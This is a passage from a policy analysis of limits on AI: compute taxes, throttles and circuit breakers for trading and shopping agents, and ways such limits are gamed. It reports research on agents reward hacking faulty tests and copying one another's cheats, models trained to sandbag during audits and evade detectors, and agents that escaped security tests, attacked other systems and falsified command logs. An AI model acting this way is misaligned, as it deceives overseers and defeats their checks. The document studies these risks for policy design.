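Models that anyone can download and run limit how high the tax can be. If a company can do the $10 task for $12 on its own computers with such a model, any tax above 20 percent gives it a reason to switch. If it switches, the tax raises nothing, and the worker may lose the job anyway. Officials would also need a reliable capability score for every model, as they would for triggers based on jumps in capability.

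The amount of use is easier to measure. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. The cloud company that runs the model would check the count. If that failed, the tax would be a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the system. Reliable methods for the first two steps don't exist yet. Irwin and colleagues also suggest research on registers of advanced chips and on monitoring built into the hardware, to catch companies that run their own models.

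The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose is meant mainly to replace lost government revenue and spread the gains from AI, and it would do little to slow job losses. To avoid discouraging investment, they would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else. That exemption would cover companies that replace staff with AI. A tax designed to slow replacement would have to apply to this business use.

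Critics of a compute tax reject its aim. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects to taxing computing as if it were a vice to discourage. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who calls such a tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation." Albrecht agrees that it would slow automation but disagrees that this would be good.

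### Who loses when a product comes later

Launching a useful product slowly also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a fast launch. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chairs the House panel that advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, told Bloomberg Government that self-driving vehicles could save lives, because human error causes most crashes.

About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. If a robotaxi covers 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 2,500 covers 125 million miles, on which human drivers would cause about 1.5 deaths. A fleet of 90,000 covers 4.5 billion miles, on which they would cause about 54. By this rough calculation, holding a maker to the smaller fleet would result in about 26 more deaths a year if robotaxis cause half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, and about 26 fewer if they cause 50% more.

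The smaller fleet also makes it hard to find out which is true. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of a year without a death would be

e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

and if they were twice as safe, it would be about 0.47. A year without a death is therefore weak evidence of safety. Regulators can learn faster from injuries and minor crashes, which are far more common, but a ceiling that stays the same whatever those records show will keep the cost of delay and give up much of the benefit. California's permits are better in this respect because good evidence lets a company expand.

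The design of a limit also determines whom it hurts most. A tax is hardest on people who can barely afford the product, and Irwin and colleagues warn that higher prices could push them out and widen the digital divide. With a quota on papers, the people hurt most are those with good work waiting. ICLR mentions junior researchers with a backlog of strong papers held up by poor reviews, and established researchers from other fields who don't count as qualified reviewers.

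*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* acknowledges that restraint would delay benefits to people alive today, but argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would still use a good deal of restraint. That argument concerns transformatively powerful AI, where a mistake could be permanent. It is weaker for a complaint-writing tool or a robotaxi, whose harms people can mostly see and correct. Delaying such products is worthwhile only if someone uses the time. The city office in the example benefits from slower growth because it hires staff every four weeks. If it hired nobody, the letters would still overwhelm it, only later.

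## Can the transaction rates of AI agents be capped?

AI agents take actions such as trades or purchases with little human direction. Each can act many times a second, and one person can run hundreds of them. Programmers have known for decades how to cap how fast a single program acts. Deciding what a cap should count is harder, because many small permitted actions can add up to a crash, and some problems spread among agents without any increase in activity.

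### The token bucket

The standard throttle is called a token bucket. An agent earns r permits a second, can store at most b of them, and spends one on each transaction. When it runs out, it has to wait for the next permit. In T seconds it can therefore make at most

b + rT

transactions, using its stored permits and those that arrive in the meantime. With r = 10 and b = 100, the maximum for a minute is 100 + 10 × 60 = 700. The agent can make the first 100 at once, but after that only ten a second. Over an hour the maximum is 36,100, hardly more than ten a second, so the size of the bucket matters mainly for short bursts.

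Bursts are worth allowing because most work is uneven. A shopping agent may check 80 prices when its owner asks for a new bicycle and then do nothing for the rest of the day, so it needs a large bucket that refills slowly. But the throttle doesn't check what the agent does with its permits. An agent that orders the wrong part once a second stays far below the limit of ten and makes 86,400 wrong orders in a day.

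AI companies already limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and *HiveMind* (2026) describes software that keeps a group of agents within those limits. The software counts the requests sent in the past minute and, once the count reaches the limit, holds the next request until the oldest is more than a minute old. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites slow agents down instead of blocking them. An anonymous agent would get a limited free rate, much like an anonymous human visitor, and an agent that logs in for a subscriber would get the subscriber's access. Each publisher would set its own limits.

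Some limits that look like throttles are level caps, which restrict the total number of actions rather than their rate. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy run by agents, allows each agent 40 tool calls per task. An agent may use all 40 within a second or spread them over a week. The cap does stop an agent that is stuck in a loop.

### A cap on each agent or on all of them

A cap on each agent, like STOC's cap on papers per author, doesn't cap the total. With the bucket described above, 1,000 agents can make 700,000 transactions in a minute. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) measured how well limits on each agent worked in fleets of different sizes, where the owner could tolerate a fixed total loss. The limits were enough for a fleet of ten, but losses reached 2.4 times the owner's tolerance with 50 agents, 9.7 times with 200, and 48 times with 1,000.

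A circuit breaker that stopped the whole fleet once losses reached the tolerance did much better, but only if it had up-to-date figures. With instant readings, losses ended 3 percent over the tolerance. With readings 50 time steps old, they ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, because nobody could undo what the agents had done in the meantime.

A shared budget worked best. Before any irreversible action, an agent had to reserve enough of the budget to cover the possible loss. The fleet then stayed at about half the tolerance, whatever its size. Because the budget limits money at risk rather than the number of transactions, it also works better against an attacker who splits a large payment into small ones. Per-agent limits let through all of a $1.5 million transfer split this way, while the shared budget let through $459,000.

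Agents that share a budget can use it up too early. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, gives the example of a team of agents that shares a daily pool of credits for an online service. No agent has a reason to save credits, so the pool runs out early and even the agents that used little have to stop. This resembles the rush before a trading halt, because those who act first benefit when everyone shares a limit. Giving each agent its own quota within the total would prevent the rush, but some agents would leave part of their quota unused while others waited.

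Someone must also be able to see the whole population of agents. A company can see all of its own agents, and a marketplace can require this visibility as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues point out that no central authority can set rules for everyone on the open internet, so an organization can be sure only of the limits on its own agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists coordinating throttles across agents, tools and tasks as an open problem.

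### From higher fees to a full pause

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) present the most developed plan for a population-wide trigger in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that a large group of ordinary agents could together become as capable as one very advanced system. They therefore propose that agents trade with one another inside a controlled market, with few and closely watched connections to the internet and the real financial system.

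Circuit breakers in this market would monitor for a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a surge in new tools made by agents. The mildest tier of response would automatically raise transaction fees for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market, or throttle them. The most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity. Full activity would resume once overseers had identified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

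Tomašev and colleagues also consider a small permanent tax on every interaction between agents, based on taxes that economists have proposed to discourage rapid financial trading. When a message costs almost nothing, an agent can negotiate by sending thousands of offers. A tax of a tenth of a cent would add ten cents to the cost of 100 price inquiries and $1,000 to the cost of a million. The researchers concede that such a tax would have downsides.

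Similar triggers would apply to capability. If an agent created new agents unusually fast, or if success rates on test tasks suddenly jumped, the market could quarantine the agents involved and restrict their computing power.

The plan gives no thresholds, and it would be hard to set one for the transaction count. The count rises every month in a growing market, so a fixed threshold would soon be too low, as happened with the first American trading halts. A threshold on the growth rate would avoid this problem, but harmless events could trigger it, such as a holiday sale that doubles traffic within minutes.

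Dangerous behavior may also add little traffic. Reid and colleagues give the example of a market for insurance or household energy in which many customers use buying agents. One seller cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all switch to the next seller, and so on. Each agent makes only a few transactions, but they all make them at the same time. The framework therefore recommends monitoring how strongly agents' actions are correlated, for instance how many switch sellers at once, and using tiered breakers to slow or pause trading when the correlation gets too high.

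Reid and colleagues also suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, to give sellers, regulators and other agents time to respond. But if the delay is the same for every agent, those that react at the same time will still transact at the same time. If 10,000 agents decide to buy at noon because of a price cut and each has to wait an hour, all the purchases happen at one o'clock. Random delays of up to an hour would spread them out to about 167 a minute.

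### Four hundred agents and one headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how trading agents built on language models behave in a crowd. They first gave three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, a series of market situations in which the model held 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. Some situations included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. The DeepSeek and Google models sold every time the report appeared, and the OpenAI model sold 77 percent of the time. Each sale was for all or nearly all of the model's shares.

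The models responded differently to price changes when there was no headline. The OpenAI model never traded on them. The DeepSeek model often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money. The Google model sometimes did the same, but it also bought after some falls.

Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of simulated agents with these habits into a market for one share with a true value of $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published trading agent took to reason. Other simulated traders knew the true value and bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below it. The price should therefore stop falling roughly when they buy as fast as everyone else sells:

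fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

The formula predicts that in a market without agents, a program selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, will lower the price by $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6 percent. Four hundred agents together own the same number of shares, but after a fake headline they sell them within about four minutes, at up to 500 shares a second. The formula predicts a fall of about $6, but the simulated price fell by 9.6 percent. This is probably because each agent sold all its shares in one order, which made the price more volatile, and each sale in this market moves the price more when it is volatile. The price fell by at least 5 percent in every run with 400 agents.

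The agents did far more damage when they sold about the same number of shares faster. A token bucket on each agent would not have slowed the sales, because each agent needed to place only one order. Even the total across all agents was only about 100 orders a minute.

The pace of decisions did matter. In a separate test, where the market had already begun to crash for outside reasons, 400 agents with the DeepSeek model's habits deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 percent when they decided every four minutes, and to 35.9 percent when they decided every minute. Giving each agent its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes spread out their orders. With this change, the market crashed after the fake headline in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, but still crashed in 97 percent of runs with 600.

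### Brakes outside the model

Two controls that don't depend on the language model worked much better than slowing the agents down. The model may be too slow or may be relying on a false report.

The fast reaction path freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price drops within one minute by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement. Other traders can keep trading, so there are still buyers during the freeze. An exchange-wide halt would stop those buyers too.

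The hard limits cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 percent of the value of a full position. They use the broker's prices, not anything the model has read. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents that behave like the DeepSeek model.

| Market | Fake headline | Steady selling program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
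| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents with hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents with the fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With both controls, the agents no longer caused crashes or made them worse. Most of this improvement came from the fast path. With hard limits alone, the market still crashed in 6 percent of the headline runs, because agents sold before their losses were large enough to trigger the limits.

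An important feature of the hard limits was that they stopped an agent without selling its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried an ordinary stop-loss, which sells once the loss reaches 3 percent. In 400 of 450 runs the price fell by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own 3 percent threshold. Portfolio insurance caused sales that led to more sales in the same way in 1987.

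The moving price bands that American exchanges use for single shares did not help after the fake headline. They triggered no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' selling took about four minutes, and the five-minute average at the center of the band fell along with the price.

A drawback of the fast path is that the agents' own trades can trigger it in quiet markets. It froze 400 agents with the DeepSeek model's habits about 0.6 times per calm hour, and agents with the Google model's habits 2.4 times. Loosening the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 per hour.

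Trading halts tend to help less when the bad news is true, so Wang and Saxena tested that case too. When the share's real value fell by 8 percent, uncontrolled agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value. This left the agents' owners 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With both controls, the price settled within 0.1 percent of the new value.

These results come from a simple market in which some traders always know the true value and never run out of money. In real crashes buyers often withdraw, so the controls might not restore the price as neatly. The simulation also puts the controls on every agent, and agents without them could still start a crash. But a crash doesn't require many agents by current standards. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1 percent of the agentic trading accounts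 that the broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026, though they would all have to trade the same share in the same way.

None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. None of the seven with published code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

### Limits on machine orders in real markets

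Stock exchanges have long limited orders from ordinary trading programs, and the results have depended heavily on which orders the limits count. In September 2012 the Oslo exchange began charging traders 0.05 kroner for each message (an order, change or cancellation) they sent in a month beyond 70 per completed trade. A trader who completed 1,000 trades and sent 100,000 messages would pay for 30,000 of them, a fee of 1,500 kroner, then about $260.

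When counting messages, the exchange left out orders that stayed in place for more than a second and changes that improved the price or increased the amount on offer. Both make it easier for other people to trade. The fee therefore fell mainly on orders that a program placed and withdrew almost at once.

Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that the fee did not significantly harm trading. Compared with shares the fee was unlikely to affect, the shares most exposed to it showed no significant change in bid-ask spreads, volatility or the amount on offer. Trading conditions in Oslo also did not worsen relative to those on other exchanges that traded the same shares. The comparison between shares is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, because the exchange also began closing an hour earlier that month.

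The fee's effect on traders' behavior is less clear. In the only 64 cases where a trader had sent more than 50 messages per trade in a particular share in May, the ratio was 36 percent lower on average by September. In the other cases, it rose by an average of 54 percent. Unusually high and low figures tend to move back toward normal, so some of the drop would probably have happened without the fee.

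Italy and Canada had worse results with cruder rules. Italy charged traders who exceeded 100 orders per trade in a day and made no exception for useful orders. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a study by Friederich and Payne that found spreads widened by 15 percent when the fee came in. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that spreads widened by 9 percent when Canada began charging for messages as well as trades. The high-frequency traders who normally stood ready to buy and sell had pulled back.

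A tax or throttle on AI agents could go wrong in the same way. A shopping agent that asks 100 stores for a price and buys from one has a ratio of 100 to 1, but its requests help its owner and push the stores to compete. An agent that places 100 orders and cancels 99 has the same ratio and only does harm. One option, based on Oslo's approach, is to exempt useful messages, but someone would first have to define them for each kind of market.

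European rules put limits on the trading firm itself. Under RTS 6, a technical standard for algorithmic trading in force since 2018, a firm must cap the number of messages its systems send. It must also have a throttle on repeated trades, which switches the system off after a set number of automatic executions until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms also need a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders. Each firm chooses its own numbers, so the throttle can fit its business, but nobody adds up the orders of different firms.

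Since July 2025, China's stock exchanges have classed an account as high-frequency if it places or cancels at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day. Crossing either threshold doesn't halt trading, but it brings closer supervision: the account has to report more information and may have to pay higher fees. Like the two parts of a token bucket, the per-second threshold catches bursts and the daily one catches steady activity, since 20,000 orders over a trading day of about four hours average only 1.4 a second.

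All these rules were written for programs that send huge numbers of orders. An agent that sells its owner's 300 shares in one order would not come near any of the thresholds in Oslo or China.

### The Bank of England considers a market-wide brake

The Bank of England has gone further than most authorities in considering a brake for AI trading, but it has not proposed a rule. In January 2026, members of the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In April, the Bank rejected that description and said it was testing whether trading agents would herd, that is, all trade the same way at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

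The Bank's tone changed in June, after it had insisted for years that existing rules were good enough (Seers, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said that those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was probably unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does.

Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that, in trading, firms still used autonomous AI mostly for low-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents reacted to events in the same way, they could make a stressed market more volatile. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The work may also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere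 if faulty AI models caused a crash.

A brake that applies only when AI is at fault would need a quick diagnosis of the cause, but officials took months to reconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010. A price trigger works without a diagnosis, so regulators could avoid the problem by requiring firms to build price-based freezes into the agents themselves, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

Breeden raised different concerns about shopping and payments. People still mostly use agents for recommendations and complete the purchase themselves, but companies are working to automate that last step. Breeden asked who pays when an agent makes a mistake, how to keep rival payment systems compatible, and how customers give consent, especially for a series of purchases. These questions did not include whether to cap the rate of purchases.

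### Cheating at a constant volume

A trigger based on the number of transactions can detect trouble only if the trouble produces extra activity. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found a form of cheating by AI agents that does not show up as extra activity. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. Vaid instructed them not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

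In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat every time and 64 to be honest, and observed the other 191. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of observed agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 percent in the round after the first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

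Each agent submitted one piece of work per round throughout, so the number of submissions was the same when about 20 of the observed agents in a network were cheating as when nearly 60 were. A throttle would not have blocked any submissions, and a trigger based on transaction frequency would have detected nothing.

Vaid's smaller experiments support copying, rather than some other cause, as the reason neighbors cheat alike. When agents using GPT-4.1 saw a record of teammates' work that included one cheat marked as accepted, the share that cheated rose from 9 to 86 percent. The spread of cheating depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. On the second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

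Random checks of the work, like those proposed for companies' compute reports, would reveal problems that counting misses. If 11 percent of submissions involved cheating, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90 percent of the time.

Automatic checks on behavior can produce many false alarms, though. *AgentCity* proposes freezing an agent whose reasoning strays more than two standard deviations from its instructions. If such deviations follow a normal curve, a well-behaved agent would exceed the limit in a given direction in about 2.3 percent of checks. With an independent check at each of 40 tool calls, it would have a 60 percent chance of being frozen at least once per task.

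Finding the cheats also didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it, although nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team's record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated even after a warning.

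A throttle could therefore help indirectly. If each round took a day instead of a minute, people would have three days instead of three minutes to post a warning before the cheating reached 30 percent. The slower pace would not make any agent less likely to copy a cheat, and it would delay honest work just as much.

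## How would the limits be gamed?

People who lose money or time to a limit will look for ways to follow its wording while carrying on as before. They may exploit the threshold, the scope, the definition of what counts, the starting date or the measurement. Others may try to trigger a halt because it would hurt a rival or move a price in their favor.

### More accounts, smaller steps

A cap on each account does little to stop someone who can open more accounts, because N accounts together get N times the allowance.

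The best evidence that people do this on a large scale comes from AI companies' reports of distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

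The reported number of exchanges grew over the year. In June Anthropic told American lawmakers that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later count of 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. A token bucket that refills at ten permits a second would allow each account about a thousand times that rate.

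These counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and the company uses them to argue for export controls on chips. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee. The accounts also got around Anthropic's ban on customers in China, so they are evidence that using large numbers of accounts is practical, but not that a rate limit was the reason for it.

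The usual countermeasure is to find accounts with a common owner and apply one limit to all of them. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through their shared payment methods and synchronized requests. Moonshot used several types of account, which Anthropic found harder to connect. In February Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on the types of account that fraudsters abused most. It still reported far more copying in the summer, either because the copying grew despite the checks or because Anthropic got better at detecting it.

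AI agents can split work among themselves too. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes limiting each agent's financial commitments according to how reliably it follows rules under pressure. An agent could delegate a task only to another agent with a high enough certification, and would be liable for that agent's violations. This would stop an owner from certifying one reliable agent and sending its work through untested ones. But an owner with 100 certified agents, each with a $1,000 ceiling, could still risk $100,000 unless a ceiling also applied to the owner's total commitments.

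A company can also split a big advance into small ones. If a waiting period applied only to models that scored at least five points higher on some index than the one before, a company that improved its models by four points at a time would never have to wait. The design by annawang prevents this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The second four-point step would then count as an eight-point gain and trigger the wait. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would pay a penalty.

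Rules based on the computing power used in training have similar gaps. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists four. A developer can continue training an existing model, reuse what an older model has learned, enlarge a trained model instead of starting from scratch, or use more computing power when the model answers questions. A rule that counts only the latest training run misses much of the computation behind the model.

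Developers can also split the run itself. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, and conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that the cloud companies renting out the chips could probably detect it. Regulators could also ban the splitting itself, as American banking law does. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was obtained legally.

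### Work done elsewhere

A compute cap covers a company's own chips, so the company may pay someone else to do part of the work. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside firm that uses AI to produce training data, filters or grades the data, and sells it to the capped company. If the firm uses the capped company's own public model, the computing power appears in the accounts as customer use. The group proposes forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. The ban on purchases would be hard to apply in borderline cases, since a lot of ordinary text now comes from AI.

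Distillation similarly shifts work to another company's chips. Anthropic's chips produced the 16 million exchanges, so a limit on the copiers' own chips would have missed that part of the work.

A waiting period has a similar gap. Lifland raises the problem that a company still barred from using its own new model for research could use a rival's newest public model instead. elifland and romeo distinguish waits that cover only internal use from waits that also cover public release. The broader kind would mostly close the gap within the countries it covered, because no rival there could release a newer model early, but it would also delay everyone else's access to useful models.

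Hidden chips could undermine almost any limit on research. During a complete pause, for example, a developer might spread a secret training run over many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes surprise inspections among other methods, because evidence at one site could expose the rest of the network. MIRI acknowledges that the developer could disguise the traffic between sites but thinks such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI has an incentive to be optimistic, because it is promoting the international agreement that these methods would protect.

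### Work under another name

Relabelling work is harder to spot than hiding chips because the work still appears in the accounts, but under the wrong category. A company might record a model-improvement experiment as safety research, or a run that produces training data as customer service.

Larsen and Dean concede that their basic audit is too weak to verify a slowdown. Two of the attacks that worry them most are mislabeling capability work and doing work on outside chips, because neither requires anyone to lie. When a job could be classified as either capped or uncapped work, staff will tend to call it uncapped. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might cheat without telling the executives. Larsen and Dean want each report to state that the company has not mislabeled work or used outside chips to evade the cap, so that directors have a reason to check.

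The basic audit draws about 30 projects at random, weighted by computing power, so splitting a mislabeled project into ten equal pieces doesn't change the chance that the audit selects at least one of them. But the auditor would then read about only a small piece, which may look innocent by itself.

The job records can also be wrong without any person meaning to cheat. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) discusses AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's security tests in July 2026. Many already had the answers they needed but kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had got the answers. OpenAI's grader didn't check this. Some agents worked out how to make a record of computer commands appear to show different actions. If agents launch much of a company's research, an auditor needs records that the agents can't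 alter.

### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Larsen and Dean estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This estimate is based on argument, not a trial. They say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

If the error is 6 percent of all the company's computing power, it matters more for a tight cap than for a loose one. Under a 30 percent cap, a cheating company could use 36 percent, or 1.2 times its allowance. That rises to 1.4 times under a 15 percent cap and 2.2 times under a 5 percent cap. A government that tightened the cap in an emergency would therefore need a better audit just when companies had the most to gain from cheating.

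For the 15 percent cap, the damage is tolerable. If a company's computing power multiplies by 2.8 each year, the extra 40 percent is worth

ln 1.4 / ln 2.8 ≈ 0.33 years

of growth, or about four months. The cap would still slow the company down, but less than it appeared to.

Penalties can make up for some of an audit's weakness. In the standard economic argument, which Gans and Holden take as their starting point, cheating doesn't pay if

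chance of discovery × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a hidden project would earn a company $500 million and uses a hundredth of the computing power in the draw, so the audit has about a one in four chance of finding it. To deter the company, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter AI agents if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agents can't learn beforehand which jobs the auditor will check. A developer can also set very large penalties in an agent's training, but a company can lose only what it has, so auditors need to check companies more often.

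When cheaters can erase the evidence, bigger penalties may only lead them to hide their cheating better. In such cases, Gans and Holden recommend reducing the gain from cheating or making concealment harder. The AI Futures Project's plan to make companies publish their safety research would reduce the gain, because rivals would share in it.

### Rushing before the start

A limit that begins on a known date encourages companies to do as much as possible beforehand. The AI Futures Project counts this among the biggest pitfalls of a temporary pause, because companies might generate training data in advance and use it once training resumes.

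Suppose a government announces that in six months it will cap the share of computing power a company can spend on capabilities at 15 percent. A company that now spends 66 percent raises that to 76 percent until the cap starts. The extra work equals what the company could do in four months under the cap (10 × 6 = 15 × 4). Data and experimental results from this work would last, but an improved product may soon be out of date.

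No AI company has faced such a starting date, so the evidence comes from other fields. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from money market funds that were closer to being allowed to suspend withdrawals. Those investors had days to react, while an AI company might have months.

A short notice period gives companies less time to rush work through before a limit takes effect. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could impose a limit with little setup time, though preparation would make it work better. A longer notice period could be safe if the rule also covered work done during that period. Under the compute disclosure plan, companies record which data go into each research job, so a regulator could forbid training on data that a company generated after the announcement. Companies would need to keep those records from the day of the announcement.

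A rule that delays only large training runs lets new algorithms pile up. Lifland warns that these could cause a sudden burst of progress when the delay ends, and that spies could steal them in the meantime. Limiting research as well as training reduces this buildup.

### Scoring low on purpose

A limit that depends on test scores gives developers a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, a practice called sandbagging. Lip (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained small models to fail school-level math problems they could solve, but only when a sign of an audit was present.

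At first, a detector based on the models' answers separated deliberate failures from genuine ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.978 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After Lip retrained the main model twice in response to what the detector had caught, the score fell to 0.560, though the model's accuracy still dropped by 40 to 49 percentage points during audits. Detectors based on the models' internal activity raised false alarms instead, flagging 99 percent of examples from models whose retraining had been harmless.

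The AI Futures Project expects auditors to be able to detect sandbagging. It suggests training the model further on the tested tasks, which may bring out a hidden ability, and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to fail. Lip's results are consistent with this, because they concern detectors that examine a finished model's answers or internal activity. But they suggest that an auditor who can't retrain the model or see how the company made it shouldn't put much trust in a low score.

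A speed limit is harder to cheat this way than a level cap, because the company has to hide more points each time instead of the same few points forever. Suppose an index normally rises 3.75 points every three months and a company's real pace doubles to 7.5. To appear normal, its models must score 3.75 points too low after three months, 7.5 after six and 15 after a year. By then the company is hiding a year of ordinary progress. Customers would probably notice once they used the models, but they would have no chance to if the company kept the models to itself.

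If a rule compares today's pace with that of an earlier period, the company can also make today's look slower by overestimating the earlier one. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the baseline before anyone knows what will depend on it.

### Pushing a price to its limit

Some people gain when a limit takes effect. The clearest evidence comes from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, where most shares may rise or fall by at most 10 percent a day. Trading continues within that range after a share reaches the limit. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Daily price limits and destructive market behavior*, used account records to show that large investors tended to buy a share on the day it hit the upper limit and sell it the next day.

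The trick works because the limit hides how far the price would have risen without it. Suppose good news justifies an 8 percent rise, but nobody knows the exact figure. If speculators push the share up to the 10 percent limit by the close, other investors can't tell whether the price stopped there because it was right or because the rule held it back. Some assume the rule held it back and pay more the next morning, when the speculators sell. The speculators don't need to coordinate, because a large rise during the day shows them all which share to buy.

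*Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, a 2017 working paper by Chen, Gao and colleagues, reports that ordinary shares in Shenzhen closed at the upper limit 21,005 times between 2012 and 2015. It found that investors with more than 10 million yuan in shares, as a group, bought 0.69 percent of a company's tradable shares on such a day and sold 0.51 percent the next day, about three-quarters of what they had bought. Investors with less than 5 million yuan did the reverse.

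Compared with similar shares, the price opened 2.44 percent higher the next day and was 2.59 percent higher after two days. It then fell for months, and after 120 trading days it was 1.21 percent below the close on the day of the limit. Shares that had risen between 9 and 10 percent without reaching the limit opened about half a percent lower the next day. The more the large investors had bought at the limit, the more the price fell later, whereas on ordinary days their purchases predicted rises.

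Large investors could also produce this pattern by buying ahead of people who buy whatever has gone up. To separate the two explanations, Chen, Gao and colleagues studied 119 companies whose limit the exchange tightened from 10 to 5 percent, usually after two years of losses. Investors could see the change coming two or three months ahead, so the change itself gave them little new information about the company.

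During those months, large investors did not buy on days when a share rose more than 5 percent and sell the next day, but they started doing so once 5 percent was the limit. Days with gains above 4 percent also became substantially more common, which suggests that the tighter limit caused some of the large moves it was meant to prevent. The comparison isn't perfect, because the official label that came with the tighter limit may have changed who traded these shares, but it is strong evidence that the limit itself mattered.

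The study doesn't identify individual manipulators. It also found no such strategy at the lower limit, where speculators would have had to bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares, which was difficult and expensive in China. The Shenzhen speculators' trading could therefore explain the magnet effect at upper limits, but not a rush to sell before a market-wide halt.

### Setting off a halt against a rival

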